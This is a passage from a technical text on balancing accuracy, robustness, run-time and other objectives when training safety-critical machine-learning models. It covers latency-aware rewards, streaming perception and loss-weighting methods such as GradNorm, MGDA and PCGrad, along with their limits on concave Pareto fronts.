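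For MnasNet-A3, one of the networks that the search found, the soft reward at a target of 75 ms is 0.767 × (103/75)^−0.07 = 0.767 × 0.978 = 0.750. The same calculation for two more of the published networks gives:

| Network | Accuracy | Latency | Soft reward | Hard reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 72.0% | 75 ms | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| MnasNet-A1 | 75.2% | 78 ms | 0.750 | 0.723 |
| MnasNet-A3 | 76.7% | 103 ms | 0.750 | 0.559 |

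Under the soft reward, A1 and A3 are equally good, as intended. The target T does not affect the ranking of the networks. The exponent is the same on both sides of the target, so changing T multiplies every reward by the same constant. A target of 40 ms, for example, would give the same order.

The hard version also lets networks exceed the latency target. A1 misses the 75 ms target by 3 ms but still gets a higher reward than MobileNetV2, which meets it, because A1's higher accuracy more than offsets the penalty of about 4% for being 4% too slow. If 75 ms were a safety deadline, the reward would have selected an unacceptable network, so a deadline is better expressed as a constraint.

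In the experiments, the hard version made the controller concentrate on fast networks. The soft version also explored networks below 40 ms and above 110 ms, so one search produced several useful trade-offs between accuracy and run-time. Each search tried about 8,000 architectures and took 4.5 days on 64 of Google's machine-learning processors. A1 was 1.8 times as fast as an enlarged MobileNetV2 and 0.5 points more accurate.

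### Hardware-aware choices in 2025 and 2026

MnasNet searched for an architecture and ran every candidate the same way on the same phone. More recently, Chen and colleagues kept their networks fixed and compared five ways of running them. For the network with 745,000 parameters, changing the compiler reduced the 99th-percentile run-time on the same processor core from 1,234 µs to 96 µs. One core was faster than the A100 GPU for seven of the nine networks that could run on both. The smallest network took 3.6 µs on the core and 28 µs on the GPU.

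These measurements also show that a test can understate a network's run-time. With one software package, the network with 745,000 parameters took 89 µs when the program called it 1,000 times per second, but 228 µs at its actual rate of 400 times per second. Networks that share a GPU can also delay each other. When all eleven networks shared the A100 and the software gave each a priority, they missed 39,321 deadlines over three runs. The networks missed none after the team merged them into combined programs.

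*DVFS-Aware DNN Inference on GPUs* (2025) adjusts the GPU's clock frequency, since a slower clock can save energy. It predicts how long the network will take at each frequency and picks a suitable one. An older prediction method underestimated the run-time, so it picked too low a frequency and the network missed its deadline. For one large network with a deadline of 100 ms, even the highest frequency was too slow. A developer who trains with predicted latency risks the same error, so the finished network still needs testing on the device.

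### Scoring answers when they arrive

*Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) combines speed and accuracy without choosing a weight. Its measure, streaming accuracy, compares a detector's answer with the world when the car uses that answer, whereas ordinary tests compare it with the image the detector processed. For every video frame at time t, the test takes the latest answer the detector finished before t and compares it with the true positions of objects at t. A slow detector scores lower because the objects have moved by the time it finishes.

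They tested existing detectors on city driving videos at 30 frames per second and scored each detector by average precision (AP). AP runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, places boxes around them more accurately and raises fewer false alarms.

| Setup | Time per image (ms) | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector, ordinary test | 700.5 | 38.0 |
| Accurate detector, streaming test | 700.5 | 6.2 |
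| Fast detector, streaming | 31.2 | 6.0 |
| Intermediate detector, streaming | 56.7 | 12.0 |
| Intermediate detector with scheduling | 56.7 | 13.0 |
| With scheduling and forecasting | 56.7 | 16.7 |
| Same, with a larger input image | 93 | 17.8 |

The fast detector follows a common design rule for real-time systems by finishing before the next frame arrives, but it scores only half as much as the intermediate one because the accuracy it loses outweighs the benefit of keeping up with the camera.

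Scheduling means the detector sometimes waits for the next frame. A run takes 56.7 ms, or 1.7 frames, so when the detector finishes, the newest frame is already 0.7 frames old. If it starts again at once, it finishes at 3.4 frames with information from frame 1, whereas if it waits 0.3 frames, it finishes at 3.7 with information from frame 2. Repeating this calculation over many frames shows that waiting reduces the average age of the answers from about 3 frames to 2.5.

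Forecasting estimates each object's movement from earlier detections and shifts its box to where the object should be now. This takes under 2 ms, and with it, the best choice was a slower detector with a larger input image. In a simulation with unlimited GPUs, the score rose only to 20.3, so faster hardware alone would not have closed the gap.

Later detectors learn to predict future positions directly. *DAMO-StreamNet* (2023) reports 37.8 on the same videos, and 43.3 with four times as many pixels per image. *Transtreaming* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reports 38.2 at the smaller image size. The rise from 17.8 overstates the benefit of forecasting, because the later detectors were also trained on this dataset, whereas Li and colleagues used detectors trained on other images.

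Predicting exactly one frame ahead works only if the detector finishes on time. According to *DaDe* (2022), such a system can collapse when processing runs late. In measurements from *Transtreaming*, other work on the computer made one detector's run-time vary between 15 and 31 ms. The small version of DAMO-StreamNet normally scores higher than the older LongShortNet (31.8 against 29.8), but it scored lower when all delays were multiplied by four (19.9 against 21.6).

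Hardware also matters. Peng and colleagues found that a three-dimensional detector scored 0.391 out of 1 on a desktop GPU but 0.299 on a Jetson Orin, a small computer for vehicles and robots, where it processed only 2.1 images per second. Adding their method for predicting movement slowed it to 1.8 images per second but raised the score to 0.353. An objective that rewarded only speed would have ranked the detector lower with this method than without it.

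Streaming accuracy still trades speed against accuracy, at a rate set by how fast objects move in the test videos. A slow, accurate detector may score best in a car park, and a faster one on a motorway. *Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2022) therefore changes the detector's settings as the surroundings change. The score is also an average over frames, so one very late answer just before a collision barely affects it. A car needs a worst-case deadline even if its detector scores highly.

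### Robustness from repeated passes

Unlike adversarial training, some ways of making a model robust add run-time for every input. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If a noisy copy gets this answer with probability p and the noise has standard deviation σ, no attack within an ℓ2 distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

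The program doesn't know p and has to estimate it from the votes. Even if all n copies agree, the rule of three supports only the claim that p is at least about 1 − 3/n, with 95% confidence. The following values assume σ = 0.25 and 1 ms per copy, with the copies processed one after another:

| Copies | Lower limit on p | Guaranteed ℓ2 distance | Time | Travel at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.1 s | 2 m |
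| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.69 | 1 s | 20 m |
| 10,000 | 0.9997 | 0.86 | 10 s | 200 m |

Using a hundred times as many copies less than doubles the guaranteed distance. A GPU can shorten these times by processing many copies at once. A developer can also calculate the guarantees before deployment and use fewer copies on the road, but then the vote will more often be too close to trust.

Ensembles also need more computing resources. Martín and colleagues report that ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, proposes letting several different networks vote on the same input. This often requires two or three times the hardware. The networks can share one GPU, but each needs its own reserved part so that the others don't delay it. On the Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer of the same family, the method that Martín and colleagues tested allows only two such parts. Three voting networks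 would therefore need a larger device, or two of them would have to share a part.

Explanation methods such as LIME also take many passes. This matters less when nobody reads the explanation during the drive, because the car can store the image and a program can compute the explanation later.

### Compression can raise or lower robustness

Pruning, which removes parameters, and low-precision arithmetic, which stores numbers with fewer digits, can both make a network faster, but their effect on robustness is hard to predict. For example, if a program rounds every value to the nearest 0.1, an attacker who raises a value from 0.42 to 0.44 has no effect, because both round to 0.4. If the attacker raises it from 0.44 to 0.46, the rounded value goes from 0.4 to 0.5, so rounding turns a change of 0.02 into a change of 0.1.

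Meyers (2025) claims in the doctoral thesis *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that cheap, low-precision hardware can improve robustness without reducing accuracy. A PGD test alone is not enough to support such results, because rounding has zero gradient almost everywhere and can therefore cause gradient masking.

Pruning can remove the parameters that robustness depends on, as Wang, Ding and Wang found when they set a selected 5% of a network's parameters to zero. But *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which shrinking a network's last stage sometimes improved robustness.

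Their own method starts with a small network and adds capacity during adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it reached 56.94% robust accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 51.70% for a standard network with plain adversarial training. It used 21.4% fewer parameters but almost the same number of operations, so there is no reason to expect a shorter run-time. The smaller size explains little of the accuracy gain, since a version that grew to the full standard architecture reached 56.52%, and both versions included an additional technique for stabilising training.

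The original network's accuracy and robustness are therefore not enough to approve a compressed copy. A team has to repeat both tests on the version it will deploy, and measure that version's worst-case run-time on the target hardware while its other programs are running.

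## Choosing the weights

Once every property has a term in the objective, a team has to choose the weights that multiply the terms. No formula gives these weights in advance, so developers train models with different weights and compare the results. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017) report in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* that a single trial often takes many days. Researchers have therefore developed methods that set the weights during training. These methods can save trials, but none accounts for how much harm a failure would do.

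### Scaling, sweeping and bisecting

Developers usually begin by scaling the terms to similar sizes. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained networks to label every pixel of a street scene and estimate its distance from the camera. The labelling loss was about ten times as large as the distance loss, and most of the best trade-offs came from giving labelling less than 20% of the total weight.

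A developer can even out such differences by dividing each term by its value early in training, or by the value that a reference model reaches. Comparing the gradients is also useful, because they determine how the parameters change. For example, adding 100 to a loss makes it much larger but leaves its gradient the same, so it has no effect on training.

The next step is a sweep, which means training one model for each of several weights. Weights spaced by a constant factor, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, cover more orders of magnitude than the same number of evenly spaced weights. The runs don't depend on one another, so a team with enough computers can do them all at once.

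The team then measures each property of each model separately on held-out data. The weighted totals can't be compared across models trained with different weights, because each weight defines a different total. Degrave and Korshunova (2021), in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, observe that developers rarely plot the separate losses against each other during training. Someone who watches only the total may not notice that one of the losses isn't being optimized.

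If one weight gives too little robustness and the next gives more than necessary, the developer can bisect the interval between them. The midpoint between 1 and 10 on a logarithmic scale is √(1 × 10), or about 3.2. The developer trains a model with that weight, keeps the half of the interval that contains the target, and repeats.

A related procedure is used to search for models all along the Pareto front. Peitz and Hotegni describe it as a kind of bisection that spreads the models more evenly. It takes two trained models and trains a new one at the weight where they have equal scores. Detectors A and C from the first example both score 19 when the weight on robust error is 0.25, so the next step would be to train a model at that weight and try to get a score below 19.

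The model this search selects needs a final test on data the search did not use. Xin and colleagues also trained networks to recognise 40 attributes in photographs of faces from the CelebA dataset. With a plain weighted sum, the average error was 8.73% on the tuning data and 9.23% on the test data.

### Seven training runs for one sparsity level

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) show in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* how many runs a search for a weight can take. They repeated an experiment by Gallego-Posada and colleagues in which a small network learns to recognise handwritten digits while using at most 50% of its connections. The objective includes a weight multiplied by the network's density, which is the share of connections in use. The search was to stop when the density was within one percentage point of 50%.

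| Run | Weight on density | Density (%) | Accuracy on training images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 0.001 | 84.5 | 99.97 |
| Upper end | 1 | 25.3 | 99.97 |
| Step 1 | 0.0316 | 68.1 | 99.96 |
| Step 2 | 0.178 | 54.2 | 100.00 |
| Step 3 | 0.422 | 39.0 | 100.00 |
| Step 4 | 0.274 | 46.9 | 99.99 |
| Step 5 | 0.221 | 50.5 | 99.99 |

The density responds unevenly to the weight, which makes it hard to guess the right value. Raising the weight from 0.001 to 0.0316, a factor of 32, lowers the density by 16 points, while raising it from 0.178 to 0.422, a factor of 2.4, lowers the density by 15 points.

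The final model meets the tolerance but still exceeds the 50% limit. If the limit came from a device's memory, the team would have to use the model with 46.9% or continue searching.

Ramirez and colleagues say that overshooting the target reduces performance, but their task is too easy to show this. Training accuracy was 99.97% even at a density of 25.3%. The search was quick because a run in their sparsity experiment took about 8 minutes. For a network that takes a week to train, the same search would take six weeks, even with the two end runs in parallel, because each bisection step depends on the previous result.

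Bisection also relies on a higher weight always giving a lower density, which isn't guaranteed in real training runs. When runs with the same weight differ in density by more than the tolerance, further bisection only tracks random variation.

### Several weights and new models

A model with four objectives has three weights to choose, and the right value of one depends on the others. In the first example, clean error + 0.5 × robust error selected detector C. Here are the scores after adding run-time with a weight of 0.5 per millisecond:

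| Detector | Score without run-time | Score with run-time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 34 + 9 = 43 |
| B | 31 | 31 + 12.5 = 43.5 |
| C | 24 | 24 + 20 = 44 |

A now has the best score, although nobody has changed the weight on robust error. For C to score best again, the team would have to raise that weight above 0.525.

Tuning the weights one after another can undo earlier choices, while trying all combinations soon requires training too many models. For one pair of translation tasks, Xin and colleagues trained 54 models, using nine settings of a single weight and six learning rates for each setting. Nine settings for each of three weights, with the same six learning rates, would require training 9 × 9 × 9 × 6 = 4,374 models.

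A team also can't simply reuse the weights from its last project. A preference such as "one millisecond is worth half a point of clean error" could carry over, because it concerns measured properties in fixed units. But a training weight multiplies a proxy for such a property, and the relationship between the two changes from model to model. Ramirez and colleagues note that a coefficient chosen for one architecture or task may fail on another. For example, the weight β in TRADES had very different effects on CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

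### Uncertainty weighting

Kendall and colleagues let the training program learn the weights along with the network's parameters. Simply treating the weights in an ordinary sum as parameters would fail, because training would lower the total by pushing them to zero. They start instead from a statistical model in which the right answers scatter around the network's outputs with a standard deviation σ, one for each task. For two tasks with squared-error losses L₁ and L₂, making the observed answers as probable as possible means minimising

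L = L₁/(2σ₁²) + L₂/(2σ₂²) + log σ₁ + log σ₂

A larger σ₁ reduces the weight on L₁, while the term log σ₁ keeps σ₁ from growing without limit. Setting the derivative with respect to σ₁ to zero gives σ₁² = L₁, so the weight on L₁ is 1/(2L₁). Doing the same for σ₂ and substituting both values into the formula gives ½·log L₁ + ½·log L₂ plus a constant.

The result no longer depends on units, because measuring distance in millimetres instead of metres multiplies the squared error by a million and divides its weight by a million. But the logarithms fix the trade-off between the losses, since halving one improves the objective exactly as much as halving the other. That may be reasonable for two tasks of similar importance, but nobody has decided that it is right for a particular car or hospital. The derivation also treats each loss as a measure of noise in the data, which makes little sense for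 run-time or the number of leaves in a tree.

In one test on small street images, learned weights gave a distance error of 0.533 pixels, compared with 0.573 for the best fixed weights that Kendall and colleagues tried.

### GradNorm

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, criticise uncertainty weighting because its weights can grow too large too quickly as the losses fall. Larger weights increase the size of the training steps, and training soon deteriorates. They instead keep the sum of the weights constant and try to make all terms improve at a similar pace.

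At each step, GradNorm measures the length Gᵢ of every weighted term's gradient, usually only for the last layer that the tasks share. It also divides each loss by its value at the start of training. The ratio rᵢ compares the result with the average over all terms, so a term that has improved less than the others has an rᵢ above 1. The program then adjusts the weights to bring each gradient closer to a target length:

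target for Gᵢ = average gradient length × rᵢ^α

Suppose two terms with weights of 1 have gradient lengths of 8 and 2. The first term's loss has fallen to 40% of its starting value and the second's to 80%, so r is 0.67 for the first and 1.33 for the second. The developer still has to choose α. With α = 1, the slower term's gradient should be twice as long as the faster one's, which takes weights of 0.22 and 1.78. With α = 0, the pace has no effect and the gradients should be equally long, which takes weights of 0.4 and 1.6.

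Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues tested the method on photographs of rooms, with one network estimating distances, labels and the directions of surfaces. Lower values are better:

| Weights | Distance error (m) | Labelling error (%) | Direction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.944 | 70.1 | 0.192 |
| Adjusted during training (α = 1.5) | 0.925 | 67.8 | 0.174 |
| Fixed, derived from GradNorm | 0.939 | 67.5 | 0.171 |

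GradNorm improved on equal weights in all three tasks and added only about 5% to the training time. But the fixed weights did slightly better than the changing ones in two of the three tasks. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding a good set of weights, rather than from changing them during training.

The survey *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) distinguishes the two methods by noting that GradNorm balances the pace of learning and ignores the noise in each task. Pace can be a poor guide to weighting the terms that a safety-critical model needs. An untrained network gives nearly the same output for a clean and an attacked image, so the robustness term in TRADES starts close to zero. As the network learns to tell images apart, the term rises to many times its starting value. GradNorm would treat this rise as very slow learning and could move almost all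 the weight to the robustness term. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues suggest using a theoretical starting value where the measured one is unreliable, but someone would have to work out a sensible value for each term.

### Combining gradients with MGDA and PCGrad

Other methods work on the direction of each step. One is multiple-gradient descent (MGDA), which uses the shortest combined gradient. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, also describe PCGrad, which looks for conflicts between pairs of gradients. Two gradients g₁ and g₂ conflict when their dot product is negative, meaning that a small step that lowers one loss as fast as possible raises the other. PCGrad then removes from g₁ the part that points against g₂:

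g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²)·g₂

PCGrad does the same for g₂ and adds the two results. If the network and linear surrogate from the section on interpretability have gradients (2, 0) for the prediction loss and (−1, 1) for the surrogate loss, the dot product is −2, so the gradients conflict. PCGrad changes (2, 0) to (1, 1) and (−1, 1) to (0, 1), then adds them to get (1, 2).

| Method | Combined gradient | Fall in prediction loss | Fall in surrogate loss |
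|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| MGDA | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| PCGrad | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns show how fast each loss falls for a small step against the combined gradient. Each combined gradient is still a weighted sum of the original gradients. MGDA uses weights of 0.4 and 0.6 here. Kurin and colleagues prove that PCGrad's changes to the gradients always amount to reweighting them. PCGrad's weights in this example are 1.5 and 2, so a developer who chose those weights would take the same step.

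MGDA and PCGrad may also stop early. If the gradients are (2, 0) and (−1, 0), MGDA can combine them to zero with weights of 1/3 and 2/3, and PCGrad reduces each of them to zero. A plain sum would continue, because it can still lower one loss by more than it raises the other. Whether stopping is better depends on the relative importance of the two losses, which neither method is given.

### How fixed weights compare with automatic methods

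Kurin and colleagues compared MGDA, PCGrad and several similar methods with the simplest alternative, a sum in which every weight is 1. They tested them on images of faces, street scenes and overlapping handwritten digits, and on simulated robot tasks. When they combined the plain sum with the usual protections against overfitting, such as a penalty on large parameters, no automatic method consistently beat it. The researchers suggest that the automatic methods looked better in earlier work partly because they reduce overfitting themselves.

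The plain sum was also much faster, because it needs only one gradient per step. PCGrad was about 35 times slower with 40 face attributes and took about 30% longer with two street-scene tasks. On 50 robot tasks, the plain sum finished in roughly 15 hours, while PCGrad and MGDA needed more than a week.

Xin and colleagues tested whether automatic methods could find trade-offs that fixed weights miss. They trained small networks to translate English into both French and Chinese, and traced the front by changing one fixed weight from run to run. All the automatic methods they tried, including MGDA, GradNorm and PCGrad, produced models on that front and none beyond it. In most runs, the automatic weights hardly changed during training. For French and Romanian, one fixed 30/70 split was best for both languages, while the automatic methods stayed near equal weights and did worse.

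The two studies disagree about how much the weights matter. On street scenes, Kurin and colleagues found equal weights good enough, while Xin and colleagues found the balance between the losses crucial. One possible reason is that Kurin and colleagues could pick a different saved version of the network for each measure, so no single version had to do well on all of them. A car has to run one version, so Xin and colleagues' result is more relevant.

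Published comparisons of these methods are hard to trust. Xin and colleagues found that earlier papers reported error rates for MGDA on CelebA ranging from 8.25% to 10.82%. In their own translation experiments, a coarse search over learning rates changed the results six to seven times as much as a new random seed did. The learning rate may also explain the advantage that Kendall and colleagues reported for learned weights. They trained all the models in that comparison with the same learning rate, although learned weights can also change the effective step size.

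The ranking of the automatic methods depends on the weights in the final evaluation. MGDA was better than GradNorm and PCGrad when French counted for 90% of the score, but worse when the two languages counted equally. A developer who picks one of these methods is also picking a trade-off without seeing it stated.

Xin and colleagues found that a network four times as deep, trained with fixed weights, took about as long per training step as the small network with MGDA and performed better in both languages. A deeper network is less attractive when the model must produce its output by a deadline, because it also takes longer to run.

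Later work has not settled the matter. In their 2024 survey, Peitz and Hotegni still called MGDA by far the most popular option besides the weighted sum. In the 2025 experiments by Charalampakos and colleagues with linear surrogates, MGDA did better than a plain weighted sum, but not clearly better than one with an extra term. The 2022 studies compared different prediction tasks, not accuracy with robustness, interpretability or run-time, so their results may not carry over fully. They still set the standard of proof that an automatic method must beat equally carefully tuned fixed weights to justify its extra computation. GradNorm can still be useful for finding starting weights.

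### Why a weight does not measure importance

Miranda and Von Zuben (2015) argue in *Multi-Objective Optimization for Self-Adjusting Weighted Gradient in Machine Learning Tasks* that weights do not reflect what the user wants, although they note that a weight is usually interpreted as the importance of an objective.

Units are the simplest reason. Detector B takes 25 ms, or 0.025 s. Suppose a team writes robust error as a fraction and gives both objectives a weight of 1:

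| Detector | Robust error + run-time in ms | Robust error + run-time in s |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 + 18 = 18.60 | 0.60 + 0.018 = 0.618 |
| B | 0.42 + 25 = 25.42 | 0.42 + 0.025 = 0.445 |
| C | 0.20 + 40 = 40.20 | 0.20 + 0.040 = 0.240 |

Detector A has the best score when run-time is measured in milliseconds, and detector C has the best score when it is measured in seconds. The detectors, the weights and the team's priorities are the same in both columns. Kendall and colleagues similarly note that the best weight depends on whether the developer measures distance in metres, centimetres or millimetres.

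Rescaling every objective to run from 0 to 1 removes the units, but then the weights depend on which models happen to be on the list. Among A, B and C, robust error runs from 20% to 60% and run-time from 18 to 40 ms. B's scaled robust error is (42 − 20)/40 = 0.55 and its scaled run-time is (25 − 18)/22 = 0.32, which gives a total of 0.87. Now add detector E, which has a robust error of 19% and takes 200 ms. Nobody would deploy it in a car, but it changes both ranges:

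| Detector | Robust error (%) | Run-time (ms) | Total, scaled over A, B and C | Total, scaled over all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 42 | 25 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| E | 19 | 200 | – | 1.00 |

Adding E changes the winner from B to C. The weights are equal both times, but they imply different trade-offs between run-time and robust error. Without E, the full run-time range of 22 ms counts as much as 40 points of robust error, so a millisecond is worth 1.8 points. With E, the range is 182 ms and counts as much as 41 points, so a millisecond is worth only 0.23 points, about an eighth as much.

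Decision analysts avoid this mistake with swing weights. They ask people to imagine an option at the worst end of a stated range on every objective, and to choose the one objective they would most want to move to the best end. That improvement gets 100 points, and people rate the others against it. A team might compare a drop in robust error from 60% to 20% with a drop in run-time from 40 to 18 ms. Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, has long warned against asking how important an objective is without saying how much of it is at stake. For example, people can't usefully say whether safety is more important than cost until they know how much of each is involved.

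Swing weights also correct the ranking in the example. Suppose the team values 40 points of robust error and 22 ms of run-time equally. When E widens the run-time range to 182 ms, the swing in run-time becomes about eight times as valuable as the swing in robust error, so its weight must be about eight times as large, and B wins again. This calculation assumes that every millisecond is worth the same, which is rarely true near a deadline. It is safer to remove unacceptable models such as E before scaling, and to fix the ranges before looking at the candidates.

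Even a well-chosen weight applies only to the loss, which may differ from the property people care about. Miranda and Von Zuben give an example with two equally weighted images. One classifier assigns the right answers probabilities of 99% and 49%, so it gets the second image wrong. Another assigns them 90% and 53% and gets both right. The first classifier has the lower average cross-entropy (0.362, compared with 0.370 for the second), so minimizing the loss favors it despite its mistake.

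Automatic methods don't measure importance either, and they can contradict one another. Miranda and Von Zuben weight each loss Lᵢ by 1/(μ − Lᵢ), where μ is larger than every loss. They used this method to balance individual training images, but it applies to any set of losses. Suppose a detector has a loss of 4 for pedestrians at night and 1 for road markings. With μ = 5, the method gives pedestrians four times the weight of road markings. Uncertainty weighting uses 1/(2Lᵢ) and gives them a quarter of the weight, because it treats a large loss as a sign of noise. Both methods compute the weights from the losses alone, so neither accounts for hitting a pedestrian being worse than misreading a road marking.

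People have to judge how much each objective matters, and numerical weights are an awkward way to express that judgement. Freitas (2024), in *The Case for Hybrid Multi-Objective Optimisation in High-Stakes Machine Learning Applications*, points out that users can easily say that accuracy has priority over model size, but would struggle to justify weights of 0.8 and 0.2 over 0.67 and 0.33. An exchange rate between measured properties is easier to defend, because a doctor or a safety engineer can at least discuss whether a one-point reduction in robust error is worth ten extra milliseconds of run-time.

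### When moderate tuning is enough

Ramirez and colleagues criticize fixed weights but accept them for preferences that have no clear threshold. A hospital may want a shorter decision tree without being able to say that 12 leaves are acceptable and 13 are not. A hard limit would then impose a sharper cutoff than the problem has. They also acknowledge that a few trials often produce an adequate model and that a fixed weighted sum works with ordinary training software.

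A rough search works best when the result changes little over a wide range of weights, as Ross and colleagues found for their penalty on forbidden inputs. If a sweep shows such a plateau, the team can choose a weight near its middle and stop searching, since further bisection would mostly measure differences between random seeds.

If a detector has a deadline of 100 ms, it fails at 110 ms however good its other scores are. The weight on run-time would have to be chosen so that the trained detector meets the deadline, and any change to the network could change the weight needed. For such requirements, Ramirez and colleagues recommend stating the limit itself and letting the training procedure adjust a multiplier in place of the fixed weight.

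## Trade-offs that no choice of weights can reach

Searching for a weight makes sense only if some weight produces the trade-off the team wants. The model that scores best under a positive weight is never dominated, but a model can be undominated and still not score best under any weight.

### Why no weight selects detector B

Detector B from the invented table is such a model. A has a clean error of 4% and a robust error of 60%, B has 10% and 42%, and C has 14% and 20%. With the score clean error + w × robust error:

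B beats A if 10 + 42w < 4 + 60w, which means w > 1/3

B beats C if 10 + 42w < 14 + 20w, which means w < 2/11

Since 2/11 is smaller than 1/3, no w meets both conditions. B comes closest at w = 0.25, where it scores 20.5 and the other two score 19.

On a plot of robust error (vertical axis) against clean error (horizontal axis), the straight line from A to C falls by 4 points of robust error for each point of clean error, so it passes through 36% at B's clean error of 10%. B lies 6 points above it. A line of equal weighted totals sliding towards the origin therefore always passes B before it has passed both A and C, which means that at least one of them has a lower total than B whatever the weights. If B's robust error were 30%, B would lie below the line from A to C, and every weight between 0.2 and 0.4 would select it.

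The same holds for a whole Pareto front. A string pulled tight underneath the front from one end to the other would follow it where it bows towards the origin (a convex stretch) and cut straight across where it bows away (a concave stretch). Optimising a weighted sum finds only models that touch the string. Ramirez and colleagues call the string's path the convex envelope of the trade-off curve.

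Whether any choice of weights can select a model depends on which objectives are in the weighted sum. With a weight of 0.8 on robust error and 1 on run-time in milliseconds, A and C both score 70, and B has the best (lowest) score, 68.6.

### A small change of weight and a large jump

Ramirez and colleagues adapt a continuous example from Degrave and Korshunova. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. As x grows, cos x falls from 1 to 0 and sin x rises from 0 to 1. If ε is 0.6, the best permitted choice is x ≈ 0.64, where sin x = 0.6 and cos x = 0.8.

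The weighted sum is cos x + c·sin x. Its second derivative, −cos x − c·sin x, is negative inside the interval, so the sum is concave and its minimum is always at an endpoint. The sum is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. For any c below 1, the minimum is therefore at π/2, where sin x is 1 and breaks the limit. For any c above 1, it is at 0, where sin x is 0 but cos x is 1, its worst value. Changing c from 0.99 to 1.01 moves the solution from one endpoint to the other, so bisecting c would converge on c = 1 without bringing the solution close to x = 0.64.

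Gradient descent makes the result harder to interpret, because where it ends depends on where it starts. The weighted total peaks where tan x = c, which for c = 0.75 is at x ≈ 0.64, the solution the developer wants. A run that starts at 0.5 ends at 0, although the total is lower at π/2. Degrave and Korshunova observe that changing the weight on a concave front only changes how many starting points lead to each end. When a front has several concave stretches, a slight change of weight can move the result to a different part of the front, even from the same starting point.

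### Evenly spaced weights, unevenly spaced models

A convex front has no such gaps, but a sweep of weights can still miss most of it. Indraneel Das and John Dennis explained in 1997 that this happens because each weight corresponds to a slope of the front. On a nearly straight stretch the slope barely changes, so a tiny range of weights covers a long piece of the front. At a sharp bend, many different weights give almost the same model.

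Suppose the two losses are x² and 9(1 − x)², and the developer minimises w times the first plus (1 − w) times the second:

| w | First loss | Second loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 9.00 |

The step from 0.75 to 1 skips more than nine tenths of the front's length.

*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) corrects the spacing of models along the front. It trains models at an initial set of weights, measures the distances between neighbouring models on the front, and estimates what fraction of the front's length lies below each weight. It then picks new weights that should divide the length equally, and repeats the process. The spacing still depends on the units in which the developer measures each loss. The guarantee also assumes that the losses become convex after a suitable change of variables, which rules out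 gaps in the front.

A jump in a sweep may therefore be a gap in the front or just a steep stretch of it. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%, and tried 20 weights between 0 and 100. At a weight of 1 the average was 54%, and at the next weight, 2.15, it was 75%, while accuracy fell from 99.5% to 74%. They acknowledge that a weight in between might hit the target. A developer can tell which it is by testing weights closer and closer together around the jump. If the models on either side stay far apart across several random seeds, the front probably has a gap there.

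### Gaps in linear models

Even a simple model can have a concave front. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies linear networks that perform k prediction tasks on the same input. The network first reduces the input to q numbers, then computes the prediction for each task as a separate linear combination of them. If q is at least k, every task can reach its lowest loss at once, so the front is a single point and any weights find it. If q is smaller, improving one task can worsen another because they share the same q numbers.

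For q = 1, whether weights can reach the whole front depends on how the tasks' best possible predictions correlate. Predicting −y is as hard as predicting y, so the sign of each task is arbitrary. Hu and colleagues prove that weights can reach the whole front if some choice of signs makes every pairwise correlation zero or positive. They also prove that, under mild technical assumptions, weights miss part of the front if no such choice exists.

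With two tasks, flipping the sign of one is always enough to remove a negative correlation. With three, suppose the first task correlates positively with the other two, which correlate negatively with each other. Flipping any task changes two of the three signs, so at least one correlation is always negative. For randomly drawn tasks, the chance that flips can remove every negative correlation shrinks exponentially with the square of the number of tasks.

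They tested this on data from a robot arm, with three tasks that fail the condition and q = 1. Even with 100,000 random sets of weights, the solutions clustered where one or two tasks did well because the rest did poorly. A large area in the middle of the front stayed empty, although multiple-gradient descent found balanced solutions there.

This result partly answers Xin and colleagues' finding that automatic methods never got beyond the front traced by fixed weights. Their translation experiments used two tasks at a time, and the linear theory predicts no gap in that case. But a single shared number is an extreme bottleneck, and the proofs cover only q = 1 and q = k − 1 in linear networks.

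### Whether large networks have convex fronts

Nobody appears to have settled this for the objectives of a safety-critical model. Hu and colleagues argue that the Pareto front also shrinks to a point in wide enough nonlinear networks. Their argument is reassuring for tasks that compete only for capacity, but a tight run-time limit keeps a network small, and widening the network doesn't remove a conflict between accuracy and speed.

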